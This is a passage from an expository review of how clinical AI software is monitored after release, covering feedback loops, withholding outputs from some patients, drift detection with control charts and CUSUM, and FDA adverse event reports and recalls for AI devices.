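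They also prove, under similar assumptions, that a model which is well calibrated both before and after release has not been useful. Either doctors treat everyone as before, or they have changed treatment only where the change doesn't affect outcomes. A hospital that requires an alarm's calibration to stay constant is in effect requiring the alarm to have no influence on outcomes. They criticize the FDA's principles on machine learning and change control plans because the monitoring these describe seems to centre on predictive performance, which can't detect a harmful prediction that confirms itself.

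A low AUROC in live use might therefore be a sign of success, and van Amsterdam and colleagues suggest that results such as those of Wong and colleagues could be read this way. But feedback is unlikely to explain the poor performance of the first version of Epic's sepsis model. Of every 100 patients with recorded sepsis at Michigan, it flagged 33 and missed 67. If its true sensitivity had been 80%, it would have flagged 268 patients heading for sepsis for every 67 it missed. Its alerts would then have had to prevent sepsis in 235 of those 268 patients, or 88%, which is more than any sepsis treatment is known to achieve.

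Retraining a model can reinforce a prediction that helped cause the outcome it predicted. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) gives a hypothetical case about ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. A model trained on records from 2015 to 2020 predicts a 9% chance of survival for patients with severe lung failure who have had a stem-cell transplant, and the hospital offers ECMO only at 10% or above. The patients die without it, and the retrained model predicts a 0% chance. Because none of these patients receive ECMO, the data never reflect later improvements in it.

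In *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare*, Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020) simulated this kind of loop with about 31,000 intensive care stays in Boston. Whenever their model wrongly predicted death, they assumed that a trusting doctor would switch the patient to palliative care, and that the patient would die. They retrained the model repeatedly on the altered records. The share of survivors it wrongly predicted would die started at 20% and kept growing, while the AUROC barely changed. A model trained on the earliest two years of data and never updated did better than one retrained every year on the altered data.

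Adam and colleagues call this a worst-case analysis, because few doctors would follow every prediction. When they let the simulated doctors rely partly on their own judgement, the errors grew much more slowly. Trusting the software too much therefore causes bad data as well as bad decisions.

### Correcting for the treatment

An analyst who knew how many events the alarm had prevented could undo the distortion. Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, derive the formulas, which in simpler notation are:

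Sensitivity = 1 − m ÷ (r + e)

Positive predictive value = (r + e − m) ÷ a

In these formulas, r is the share of all patients who had a recorded event (6% in the example), e the share who avoided one because of the software (4%), m the share who had an event without being flagged (2%), and a the share who were flagged (17%). They give the correct sensitivity, 1 − 2 ÷ 10, or 80%, and the correct positive predictive value, 8 ÷ 17, or 47%.

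Nobody can observe e, so Ansari and colleagues estimate it by multiplying the treatment's average effect on the patients who received it by the share of patients treated, then subtracting the same product for the period before release. The resulting sensitivity and positive predictive value depend heavily on the assumed effect. If the hospital assumed that treatment prevented a quarter of events instead of half, it would calculate a sensitivity of 73% and a positive predictive value of 31%. If it assumed two-thirds, it would get 86% and 71%. Estimating the effect from routine records raises the confounding problem that divided the two sides over TREWS, so a randomized trial of the treatment is a much better source.

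Ansari and colleagues have tested the method only in simulations, where its estimates were close to the true figures. The method covers software that makes one yes-or-no prediction per patient and influences staff only through its alerts. A sepsis score that updates every hour on a screen everyone can read meets neither condition.

A simpler approach is to add the treatment to the model as another input. This can backfire because doctors treat the sickest patients, so the model may associate treatment with higher risk and raise the predicted risk of people whom treatment has made safer. Balcarcel and colleagues prefer models that estimate each patient's risk under a specific treatment. Ideally, these models would use data from randomized trials, because estimates based on routine records are open to confounding.

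#### Using only untreated patients

Analysts can also leave out everyone who was treated. Suppose that 90 of the 170 flagged patients have a raised lactate and 80 have a normal one. Without treatment, 72 of the 90 and 8 of the 80 would go into shock, so the positive predictive value is 47%. Staff treat 80 of the patients with a raised lactate and 20 of those with a normal one. Of the 70 untreated patients, 10 have a raised lactate and 60 have a normal one, and 14 go into shock. The positive predictive value then appears to be 20%, because staff mostly left the healthier patients untreated.

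Weighting corrects this if staff chose whom to treat by lactate alone. Each untreated patient with a raised lactate counts as nine people and each one with a normal lactate as one and a third, which gives 80 cases among 170 patients, or 47%. But the ten untreated patients with a raised lactate represent 90, and if by chance six of them had gone into shock instead of eight, the estimate would drop to 36%. If staff had treated everyone with a raised lactate, weighting would not work, because that group would have no untreated patients.

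A maker can retrain its program after dropping every patient the program flagged. In simulations by Adam and colleagues, this worked almost as well as removing exactly the records the model had corrupted. But the new data then contain none of the patients the program is meant to find. In the hospital example, the maker would keep 830 patients, with 20 events among them, and would depend entirely on old records to learn about high-risk patients. Vaid and colleagues found that dropping treated patients did not fully restore performance in their simulations. They recommend that hospitals record when clinicians act on a prediction, because otherwise a maker can't tell which data the software has affected.

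### Withholding the output from some patients

The cleanest remedy is to let the program score every patient but hide the output for a randomly chosen group. Doctors treat these patients as they would without the software, so their outcomes show how accurate the program is and provide retraining data that its output hasn't affected. Comparing the two groups also shows whether the program helps, as in the SCREEN trial. In the example, 10% of the patients whose scores were hidden would go into shock, compared with 6% of the others.

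The group has to be chosen by randomization. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues stress that patients who received a score but no treatment are no substitute, for the reason the lactate example illustrates. Testing software silently before launch applies the same idea temporarily. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* (2026) describes a British hospital that stored a program's predictions for six months, covering 1,052 admissions, without showing them to clinicians. A silent period raises few ethical concerns and provides data that the predictions haven't influenced, but only until the program goes live.

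Withholding the output harms some patients if the program works. Suppose the hospital treats 20,000 patients a year and hides the output for 10% of them. Of these 2,000, 200 would go into shock, and the measured sensitivity would have a 95% interval of about 74% to 85%. The program would have flagged 160 of the 200, and treatment would have prevented shock in half of those, so withholding the output leads to 80 avoidable cases of shock a year. Hiding the output for only 1% of patients reduces this to 8 cases but widens the interval to about 58% to 92%.

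Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues show how to choose a size that balances these costs. They prove that the total cost can grow in proportion to N^(2/3), where N is the number of patients. At that rate, eight times as many patients means only four times the cost, so withholding suits a national risk score better than one hospital's alarm. Their example is a British score for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous rise in blood pressure in pregnancy. Doctors use the score to decide who should take aspirin.

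### Whether withholding is ethical, and whether it is still routine care

Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues argue that withholding a score for some patients can be more ethical than showing it for all of them. The harm from withholding is limited to those patients, whereas a score that drifts, or that its maker retrains on distorted records, becomes inaccurate for everyone. The argument holds only if the score drifts enough to matter and there is no other adequate way to correct it. It is strong for a score that guides preventive medicine over years, but weaker for an alarm about imminent shock, where each withheld warning may result in a death.

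Chislett, Aslett and colleagues (2024), in *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management*, accept the general case for hold-out sets but argue that withholding the score may be unjustifiable, even with volunteers, where it could directly harm patients. They compare three ways of choosing who goes without the score. Simple random selection gives the least biased data, but the patients don't consent. Selecting whole hospitals or regions lets each doctor treat all patients alike, but care then depends on where people live. Volunteers have agreed to forgo the score, but they differ from other patients, so a model retrained on their data may serve everyone else worse.

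Consent is the hardest of these issues. Chislett and colleagues note that in the UK a doctor doesn't need a patient's consent to use a risk score. Withholding a score is different, because it benefits future patients more than the patient whose score is withheld. That patient can still have any treatment their doctor recommends, but the doctor has less information when deciding what to recommend.

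Ansari and colleagues describe permanently withholding the software's output for a group of patients as "a perpetual or recurring randomized controlled trial", and think the ethical problem grows as the software becomes the standard of care. Hiding the output is easy to defend when a hospital first installs a program, because nobody knows whether it helps, but becomes much harder to defend if the first year's comparison shows that it saves lives. Withholding the output only for short periods, repeated when there are signs of drift, would affect fewer patients but leave longer gaps between measurements unaffected by the software's output.

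Chislett and colleagues present withheld groups mainly as a way to keep a model accurate and only secondarily as research. Either way, a random draw determines which patients' doctors receive no warning. The outcomes can still count as real-world evidence, as in other trials run through health records. But care in the withheld group is no longer routine in the usual sense, and the sponsor may need an investigational device exemption, which it would not need to analyse the distorted records.

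## Statistical methods for detecting a decline

If a program detected 80 of 100 ill patients last year and 74 of 100 this year, it may have got worse, or the hospital may have had harder cases. The difference could also easily be due to chance, even if staff confirmed every diagnosis and corrected for the effect of their own treatment.

Monitoring is used to tell a real decline from a chance one. The hospital chooses a measure, such as sensitivity, and a baseline, the measure's value in a period when the software worked well. It also decides how large a fall would matter to patients, what rule will raise an alarm, and what staff will do in response. It should make this plan before the data arrive, because anyone who has seen the figures can pick whichever measure held steady. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues,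 2025) cites a review that found such a plan for only 9% of the AI healthcare tools registered with the FDA.

The number of false alarms a hospital can accept depends on how it plans to respond to an alarm. Checking whether laboratory results still reach the program might take an hour, so one false alarm a month does little harm. Switching off a program that finds septic patients requires stronger evidence. Feng, Phillips and colleagues (2022), in *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement*, recommend looking for the cause before choosing a remedy, because the wrong remedy can do harm. The review *Agentic systems in computational pathology* describes work by Roschewitz and colleagues showing that recalibration can make predictions worse if someone mistakes a change in the inputs for a change in how common the disease is.

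### Watching inputs and outputs

A hospital can check a program's inputs and outputs without waiting for a diagnosis. For a single input, such as age or a lactate result, it can use a control chart, which plots a measure over time with limits that mark its normal range. A separate chart for the share of missing values is useful because performance declined alongside missing and late inputs in Kopanitsa's four live systems.

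An X-ray has too many pixels to chart each one, so developers use a neural network to condense each image into a shorter list of numbers, then measure the distance between the old lists and the new ones. *A Comprehensive Drift-Adaptive Framework for Sustaining Model Performance in COVID-19 Detection* tracked one such distance, the maximum mean discrepancy, for a program that detects COVID-19 from recordings of coughs. Another method is to train a classifier to tell old images from new ones. If the two sets don't differ, the classifier will do no better than chance. If it correctly sorts 600 of 1,000 images that weren't used to train it, the data have almost certainly changed, because chance alone would give about 500.

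*Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms* (Koch, Baumgartner and Berens, 2024) compared three methods on 130,486 retinal images by simulating changes in the patients and in image quality. One of them, a classifier, did best overall. With 1,000 images it always detected the changes in image quality and in patients' other illnesses, but it needed more than 30,000 to detect a change in the ratio of women to men.

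An alarm from these methods shows that the data have changed, but not that the program has got worse. When COVID-19 arrived, Kore and colleagues could detect a change in the chest X-rays they studied, but average accuracy held steady. A change in prevalence can also cause a misleading alarm. If the illness in the worked example rose from 2% to 10% of patients, the program would flag 170 of every 1,000 patients instead of 114, with no loss of sensitivity or specificity.

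A missed decline can be more dangerous than a false alarm. If sensitivity fell from 80% to 70% and 2% of patients were ill, the program would flag 112 patients per 1,000 instead of 114, a change too small to notice in the alarm rate. Input charts would also miss a decline caused by concept drift. *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, a study of chest X-ray software, treats as separate questions whether a shift can be detected, whether it matters to the task, and whether it does harm.

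Monitoring can find harmful changes even without diagnoses, as it did in a study of 143,049 patients at seven hospitals described in the pathology review. The study also reported that updating the model after such alarms raised its AUROC by 0.44 during the pandemic, compared with leaving it unchanged. That figure is hard to believe because it implies that the unchanged model's AUROC was at most 0.56, where 0.5 is chance.

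### A trial of input and output monitoring

Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026), in *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, tested monitoring without diagnoses on two commercial chest X-ray programs, using 898 stored images at one NHS trust and 564 at another. At the first trust, the system marked 78 images as outliers, and 90% of those had a real quality problem, such as poor positioning. The count of 78 is little evidence of drift, because the researchers had set the limit so that slightly under a tenth of the images would exceed it. Finding the quality problems is more useful, because a radiographer can correct them.

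The researchers also charted how often each program reported each finding, allowing for patients' age and sex. They looked for a doubling or halving of the odds that a finding was reported, and gave each chart a 5% chance of a false alarm. Four charts signalled, three for one program and one for the other. Luis and colleagues did not adjust for the number of charts and acknowledge that some signals may be due to chance. If each program looked for 20 findings, there would be 80 charts, counting increases and decreases separately, and four would be expected to signal even if nothing had changed.

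Agreement between readers and the software can also be tracked without knowing the diagnosis. At the second trust, the modelled chance that a reader accepted the output rose from about 70% to just over 80% across ten sessions. The readers may have learned when to trust the software, or they may have stopped checking it carefully. A hospital that measured acceptance instead of accuracy would record an improvement in either case.

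The second trust has no results on inputs or outputs, because the platform deleted the raw data after 30 days, before the researchers had extracted them. A monitoring plan should therefore state how long the hospital will keep the data.

### How many confirmed cases a test needs

Comparing the output with confirmed diagnoses measures performance directly, but takes longer. Suppose the hospital wants to detect a fall in sensitivity from 80% (p₀) to 70% (p₁). It accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real fall. The number of confirmed ill patients it needs is:

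n = [(1.645 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))) ÷ (p₀ − p₁)]²

The constants 1.645 and 0.842 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the one-sided 5% significance level and 80% power. The required sample is 109 ill patients, because sensitivity is measured only on patients who are ill. If 2% of patients are ill, the hospital has to verify the outcomes of about 5,450 patients, which takes about a year at 100 patients a week.

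| Fall in sensitivity | Confirmed cases | Patients with verified outcomes | Time at 100 a week |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 80% to 60% | 29 | 1,450 | 15 weeks |
| 80% to 70% | 109 | 5,450 | 1 year |
| 80% to 75% | 419 | 20,950 | 4 years |

These figures assume that the baseline is exactly 80%. If the hospital has to estimate the baseline from its own patients, it needs about 231 cases in the baseline period and another 231 in the comparison period. If 10% of patients were ill, as in the original example, the 109 cases would arrive in 11 weeks.

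The hospital needs 545 cases in total, or more than five years of patients, to detect the same fall in each of five equally large age groups. Testing five groups also raises the chance of at least one false alarm from 5% to 23%. Limiting the chance of a false alarm to 1% in each group corrects for this, but the hospital then needs 174 cases per group, or 870 in total, which takes more than eight years to collect.

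Even large datasets contain few cases from small groups. Kundu, Doo and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Monitoring Bias for Subgroups in Breast Cancer Detection AI*, used 217,672 mammograms, of which radiologists had rated 7,346 as suspicious or malignant. Only 19 of those came from American Indian or Alaska Native women, and another 19 came from one model of scanner. Their simulations quickly detected declines in weak subgroups, but the researchers built the test batches by resampling, so a batch could contain more cases from a small group than a clinic would see.

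Testing repeatedly also causes false alarms. If the hospital tested each month's cases separately at the 5% level, it would have a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. Testing only once a year avoids this, but a failing program may stay in use for longer. Sequential methods, which control false alarms while results keep arriving, address both problems.

### Control charts and cumulative sums

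The simplest control chart plots sensitivity for successive batches of cases and signals when a batch falls more than three standard deviations below the baseline. With 50 ill patients in a batch and a baseline of 80%, the lower limit is 63%. If sensitivity dropped to 70%, only about one batch in seven would fall below that limit. The chart tests each batch separately, so a long run of slightly poor results does not trigger a signal.

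A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart adds up the evidence from one patient to the next:

S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + W_t)

S_t is the running score after patient t. It starts at zero, and the alarm sounds when it reaches a threshold, h. W_t is a log-likelihood ratio, the logarithm of the ratio between the latest result's probability after the decline and its probability without one. If the program misses an ill patient, W_t is ln(0.30 ÷ 0.20), or 0.405. If it catches one, W_t is ln(0.70 ÷ 0.80), or −0.134. The score therefore rises when recent results fit a sensitivity of 70% better than 80%. It is not allowed to fall below zero, so years of good results can't delay the alarm.

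A miss moves the score about three times as far as a catch, so the hospital can simply add three points for each miss and subtract one for each catch. *Risk-adjusted observed minus expected cumulative sum (RA O-E CUSUM) chart*, an article on monitoring surgeons, describes how to judge a threshold by two averages: how many cases pass before a false alarm, and how many pass before a true one. For the hospital, with two ill patients a week, these are:

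| Alarm at | Average time to a false alarm | Average time to detect a fall to 70% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 points | 80 cases (9 months) | 26 cases (3 months) |
| 15 points | 228 cases (2 years) | 47 cases (5 months) |
| 20 points | 555 cases (5 years) | 70 cases (8 months) |

The detection times assume that the score is at zero when the decline begins, which is the slowest case. With a threshold of 20 points, the hospital would usually detect the decline sooner than if it waited for 109 cases. False alarms would come every five years on average, but there is still a roughly 15% chance of one in the first year.

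The same rule works for measures other than sensitivity. *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts* (2025) describes a CUSUM chart that signals when predicted risks no longer match outcomes. Every patient with a known outcome contributes to it, healthy or ill, so results accumulate faster than they do for sensitivity. The study tested the chart on simulated data and on an image classifier, but not on a clinical program.

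### What the experiments found

In *Quantifying input data drift in medical machine learning models*, Prathapan, Samala and colleagues at the FDA's device laboratory measured the trade-off between detection delay and false alarms. They simulated a daily performance figure that fell from 0.86 to 0.83, with a standard deviation of 0.05. They also blurred real mammograms with a noise filter, which raised the specificity of a cancer-detection program from 0.837 to 0.876. In their charts, h is the threshold in standard deviations, and k is the daily deviation that the chart ignores.

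| Change | h | k | Average delay | Average time to a false alarm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.86 to 0.83 | 4 | 0.6 | 27 days | 404 days |
| 0.86 to 0.83 | 5 | 0.6 | 37 days | 1,251 days |
| 0.86 to 0.83 | 4 | 1 | 184 days | 8,197 days |
| 0.837 to 0.876 | 4 | 0.5 | 3 days | 285 days |
| 0.837 to 0.876 | 5 | 0.5 | 4 days | 990 days |

The delay in the third row is long because k is too large for the decline. Under the log-likelihood ratio, k should be half the shift. A fall of 0.03 is 0.6 standard deviations, so k should be 0.3. With k at 1, the score tends to go down even after performance has fallen, and only a chance run of bad days can raise the alarm.

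A hospital should expect much longer delays for sensitivity. A standard deviation of 0.05 at a sensitivity of 86% requires about 48 ill patients a day. The hospital in the example would need 24 weeks to collect that many, so a delay of 27 "days" would last about 12 years. The laboratory monitored specificity in the mammogram test because the dataset contained few cancers. The test shows a danger of monitoring a single measure, because the filter raised specificity but could also have hidden cancers.

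The laboratory's *AIM-CU* tool calculates a chart's settings from the false alarm rate a user will accept, and estimates how long the chart would take to detect a given decline. A hospital can therefore judge before it starts monitoring whether detection would come soon enough to be useful.

Detection delays can be short when outcomes arrive quickly and the change is large. Feng, Phillips and colleagues simulated software that predicts a patient's blood pressure 15 minutes ahead. They changed the relation between inputs and blood pressure at the 30th patient, and the chart signalled at the 35th, with a 5% false alarm rate. Every patient supplied an exact measurement within minutes, whereas the outcomes used to check a sepsis alarm are neither as exact nor as quick to arrive.

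In *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops*, a collaboration with FDA scientists, Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2023) compared charts for monitoring software that predicts whether a patient will return to hospital within 30 days. They limited the chance of a false alarm to 10% over 4,000 patients and changed the patients' risks at the 500th patient. A chart that ignored the effect of staff acting on predictions detected the change fastest when it affected all patients, but could be one of the slowest when it affected only some. The most reliable chart checked whether predicted risks had become too extreme in any group, but an alarm from it may only mean that the program was poorly calibrated from the start.

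A chart threshold that works on data from one hospital's stable period may fail on another hospital's patients. In *KAISEN*, Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026) used CUSUM charts to track the gap in error rates between groups, with synthetic data for 16 diseases. At their reference threshold, the charts raised 27 false alarms and missed 8 real changes. These errors depended far more on which set of simulated patients was used than on the disease.

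Reports from routine use are rarer. *Statistical process control for performance monitoring and continuous quality assurance* applied control-chart rules to software that outlines organs for radiotherapy. The rules flag a run of results that stays on one side of the average or keeps rising or falling. They detected one shift, in the outlines of the upper arm bone. Experts check these outlines before treatment, so a hospital can compare the software with human judgement almost at once.

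### Late and missing diagnoses

Most predictions can't be checked until later. A program that predicts death within 30 days can't be checked for at least a month, and a missed cancer may not come to light until years after screening. Feng, Phillips and colleagues suggest monitoring an earlier outcome, such as death within five days, as a warning. The earlier outcome may have different causes, so a decline in performance on it is a reason to investigate, and steady performance is only partly reassuring.

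Delays can also bias the most recent figures. Suppose doctors confirm the illness on the same day when the program flags a patient, but take eight weeks when it doesn't. A chart of the last eight weeks will show a sensitivity of 100%, whatever the true figure. The hospital should give every patient the same follow-up period before adding them to the chart. With a threshold of 20 points, waiting eight weeks would lengthen the average detection time from 35 weeks to 43.

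If many patients never get a diagnosis, the hospital can make up for the missing diagnoses by checking a random sample of unflagged patients, the same method that corrects verification bias. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* suggests this for software that reports normal X-rays without a radiologist. These checks take a lot of work when illness is rare. In the version of the example with 2% ill, staff would have to check about 220 unflagged patients to find one whom the program missed.

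### Estimating performance without diagnoses

Some methods estimate a program's current accuracy from old diagnoses and new inputs, without new diagnoses. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) describes importance weighting, which gives more weight to old patients who resemble the current ones. Suppose the program catches 85% of ill patients under 80 and 60% of older ones, and the illness is equally common in both groups. If the older group grows from a fifth of patients to half, the estimated sensitivity falls from 80% to 72.5%.

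The estimate assumes that patients with the same readings are as likely to be ill as before. If a faulty sensor or a new germ lowered sensitivity within both age groups, the estimate would stay at 72.5%. The method can measure the effect of a change in the mix of patients, but not the effect of concept drift, which a hospital most needs to find.

Other methods estimate sensitivity from the program's own predicted risks. In the original example, 170 flagged patients with an average predicted risk of 47% imply about 80 ill people, and 830 unflagged patients with an average of 2.4% imply 20, which gives a sensitivity of 80%. But if 5% of the unflagged patients were really ill, the program would be missing about 42 people and its true sensitivity would be 66%. The estimate would stay at 80% because it uses the program's wrong risks. This weakness is serious because calibration failed first in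 three of Kopanitsa's four systems. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (2026) introduces MOVAL, a tool of this kind. The paper reports stable estimates in most of its tests and presents MOVAL as a complement to standard validation.

A few new diagnoses can make such estimates safer. *Incremental Uncertainty-aware Performance Monitoring with Active Labeling Intervention* (2025) describes a method that tracks gradual changes, calculates how uncertain its estimate has become, and requests a limited number of diagnoses when the uncertainty is high. This seems a better use of clinicians' time than checking a fixed number of patients every week, provided the changes are gradual.

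Agreement between several models is another substitute for a diagnosis. A policy brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) describes a system that compares a program for detecting brain bleeds with five independent models. When they disagree, the radiologist knows to look more carefully. The comparison requires no access to the program's inner workings, so a hospital could use it with a commercial product. It offers less protection if a new scanner causes all six models to make the same error.

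### Pooling hospitals

Ten hospitals that each see two ill patients a week would together collect 109 cases in under six weeks, while one alone would take about a year. Pooling their data helps if the cause affects all of them, such as a faulty update. But if sensitivity falls from 80% to 70% at only one hospital, the pooled figure drops to 79%. Detecting that drop would take about 10,000 cases, or nearly ten years, compared with about a year using the hospital's own records. A maker therefore needs both a pooled chart and a separate one for each hospital.

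The hospitals' separate charts can't all use the same settings. In *Statistical process monitoring to improve quality assurance of inpatient care*, Hubig, Lack and Mansmann (2020) used simulations to study CUSUM charts of hospital care, and they stress that a hospital's size and usual failure rate influence the results. Pooling the hospitals' data makes sense only if they run the same version of the software with comparable thresholds.

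Hospitals can pool their results without sharing patients' records. In federated monitoring, each hospital analyses its own data and sends only summaries, as the two NHS trusts did. The FDA has a research project on evaluating AI models this way.

### Software that writes text

Developers cannot track sensitivity over time for a program that summarises patient records, because many different summaries could be acceptable. Instead, they often use a second AI model to judge the text. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) points out that both models can change after release, for example when a supplier updates the judge. The article recommends that the judge periodically rescore a fixed set of cases and that clinicians review new cases, including some that the judge accepted.

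The statistics are also harder for large language models. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) lists several sources of drift besides users' requests, including changes to the model, the documents it retrieves, the tools it uses and its rules on what to refuse. Each output may also depend on earlier ones, whereas simple charts treat every result as independent. *Large language models require a new form of oversight* (2025) proposes monitoring general abilities, such as summarising, across all the tasks that use them. Combining the error counts for discharge summaries and referral letters would reveal a shared fault sooner, but could hide a fault in only one of them.

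Published work on monitoring these systems in hospitals seems to consist mostly of proposals, without measured detection delays or false alarm rates. Counting how often clinicians disagree with the judge would not be enough to tell whether the judge or the program had changed. If disagreements rose while the judge's scores on the fixed cases stayed the same, the program or its patients would more likely have changed, though the judge might also be scoring new kinds of cases badly.

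## What adverse event reports, recalls and registries capture

The FDA does not generally require makers or hospitals to track the accuracy of software on sale. Most of what the agency learns after authorization comes from reports of individual incidents and from recalls. It can also order studies, and for about ten years it has been trying to build a network that collects data routinely.

### When a problem becomes a report

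Under the FDA's Medical Device Reporting rules, a manufacturer must tell the agency when a device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury, or has malfunctioned in a way that would be likely to do so if it happened again. The manufacturer normally has 30 days to report, or five working days if it has to act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to public health. User error and poor labelling count as causes, as do technical faults. Hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries but can choose whether to report malfunctions.

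The FDA publishes adverse event reports on medical devices in its MAUDE database (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience). The agency lets the makers of some devices send grouped summaries of malfunctions instead of a report on each one. In *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found that 552 of 903 AI-enabled devices were eligible for summary reporting.

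A wrong prediction seldom leads to a report. Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, give the example of a device that puts a patient's chance of having a disease at 80%. If the patient turns out not to have it, the device hasn't necessarily malfunctioned, because one in five such patients should be free of the disease. If only 30 of 100 patients given that estimate have the disease, the device's estimates are too high, but no single patient's case would show this.

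Missed patients raise the same difficulty. The program in the worked example misses 20 of every 100 ill patients when working properly. If a faulty update cut its sensitivity to 70%, it would miss 30, and a doctor looking at any one of those patients couldn't tell whether the old version would have caught the illness. The doctor may not think of the program at all, since it raised no alarm. Babic and colleagues also point out that doctors may ignore a program they find useless, and the rules don't treat uselessness as a reportable problem.

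MAUDE also can't show how often a device fails, because it has no count of how often people use it. If one program has 30 reports from ten million scans and another has 3 from 100,000, the second has a tenth as many reports but ten times the rate, at 30 per million scans against 3. Even if the number of scans were public, dividing reports by scans would give only the rate of reported problems, so a maker that investigates every complaint would look worse than one that investigates few.

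### The reports on AI devices

Babic and colleagues linked 823 AI-enabled devices that the FDA had cleared through 510(k) to 943 adverse event reports from 2010 to 2023. Manufacturers had classified 91% of the reports as malfunctions, compared with 77% for devices without AI. Of the rest, 84 reports concerned injuries and two concerned deaths.

A bioMérieux system that identifies microbes in patients' samples accounts for 319 reports and DarioHealth's blood glucose monitor for 275, together 63% of the total. Babic and colleagues state that fewer than five devices account for more than 98% of the reports, but in their own breakdown the four largest product categories make up only 82%. They caution against using the totals to rank the products' safety, since the two companies may be more diligent about reporting.

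Radiology accounts for about three-quarters of authorized AI devices but few of these reports. The category for software that flags urgent scans has two reports. The two Aidoc programs of this type described earlier missed about 13% and 26% of blood clots in the lungs, so missed clots are probably common, but hardly any seem to have led to a report.

Many of the reports that do exist are hard to interpret. Both reports of a death concern DarioHealth's glucose monitor. In each, the family told the company of the death, and as far as anyone knew the monitor had not caused it. In a report that HeartFlow classed as an injury, its heart analysis gave a false negative result, and the patient later had serious chest pain and needed urgent treatment. HeartFlow traced the error to one of its analysts, not to the software. All 943 reports lack the location of the event. The date is missing from 32%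 of them, compared with 22% of reports for medical devices in general, and the reporter's occupation is missing from 30%, compared with 13%.

MAUDE is more useful for sudden failures that staff can see. The only two reports on the WAVE Clinical Platform, which lets staff monitor patients remotely, both describe emergency alerts that never reached their intended recipients. One such report can justify an investigation, even without a denominator.

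Babic and colleagues propose that makers send the FDA a quarterly update if they have significantly changed the training data or if the conditions of use have changed. The agency would then learn about retraining and new patient groups before anyone was harmed. But Babic and colleagues acknowledge that a maker can report only the changes it knows about. A hospital that reorganizes its laboratory is unlikely to tell its software suppliers.

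### Recalls of AI devices

The FDA counts corrections as well as removals as recalls, so a software maker can often carry out a recall by issuing an update. The agency sorts recalls into three classes, with Class I for faults that are reasonably likely to cause serious harm or death.

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) searched the FDA's recall database in November 2024 for 950 AI-enabled devices. It found that 60 of them (6.3%) had been recalled, with 182 recalls in total, counting a recall once for each device it affected. Makers attributed 109 of the recalls to diagnostic or measurement errors and 44 to delayed or lost functions. Another 27 involved physical or biochemical hazards, which indicates that some of the products were machines containing AI rather than software alone.

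Devices with no published clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7), after adjustment for company type, clearance year and medical specialty. Devices from publicly traded companies had 5.9 times the odds of a recall. Lee and colleagues suggest that the 510(k) process may overlook early failures. They propose that the FDA require prospective testing or issue clearances that lapse unless the maker supplies confirming data.

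The link with validation may be weaker than the odds ratio implies, because Lee and colleagues did not adjust for whether a device includes hardware. In the data from Ren and colleagues, makers had recalled 12.1% of the products that combined software with a device by the end of follow-up in August 2024, compared with 2.1% of the stand-alone programs. Companies may also be less likely to publish a clinical study for a scanner with an AI feature than for a diagnostic program, and if so, hardware would explain part of the association.

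Ren and colleagues did take hardware into account. In their raw figures, makers had recalled 7.8% of devices without a clinical study and 2.6% of those with one. For a typical radiology device that includes hardware, their model estimated a one-year recall risk of 4.9% without a study and 3.7% with one, and the uncertainty ranges overlapped almost completely. The model pulls uncertain effects towards zero by design, so the true difference may be larger. A lack of published validation is a reasonable warning sign, but these two studies don't establish that more validation would have prevented the recalls.

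Ren and colleagues also checked whether public reports of problems were associated with recalls, using MAUDE and the safety notices that manufacturers had issued in 18 European countries. Half of the 16 devices that appeared in both sources had been recalled, compared with 2.7% of the 826 that appeared in neither. Some of this association may come from counting one event twice, because a European notice often announces the same corrective action as an American recall. Of the 43 recalled devices, 22 had no matching report or notice.

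### Recalls of high-risk treatments

More evidence before approval doesn't remove the need for recalls. *Premarket clinical evidence strength and recalls of high-risk therapeutic medical devices* (Mooghali, Arshad and colleagues, 2026, *JAMA Health Forum*) covers 193 therapeutic devices given premarket approval between 2014 and 2023. According to *Study highlights limits of premarket evaluation for identifying recalls* (Craven, 2026), 68 of the devices (35.2%) had a serious recall by July 2025, and 20 had a class I recall. The median time from approval to recall was 2.6 years, whereas the main trials had followed patients for a median of only six to nine months. Causes that predated approval, such as design faults, accounted for 72% of the recalls.

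Serious recalls were more common among devices for which the FDA had required a further study after approval (40.0% versus 22.6%). This is probably because the agency requires studies of the devices that worry it most, though the studies may also have uncovered some of the faults. Mooghali and colleagues found a few patterns, such as more recalls of life-supporting devices, but little else that would let a regulator predict which devices would fail. They concluded that surveillance has to make up for the limits of review.

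The gap between 35% for these treatments and about 5% or 6% for AI devices does not mean AI software is seven times safer. Almost three-quarters of the treatments were implants, whose broken parts eventually become obvious to the patient or surgeon. The treatments had also been on the market longer than most AI devices.

### What a recall reveals about performance

A recall shows that somebody noticed a fault and the maker acted on it, but it doesn't give the number of patients affected or the device's sensitivity before or after the correction. Lee and colleagues could not count software updates that makers had not labelled as recalls. If a company found that its program had become less accurate and quietly retrained it, the correction might never appear in such a study.

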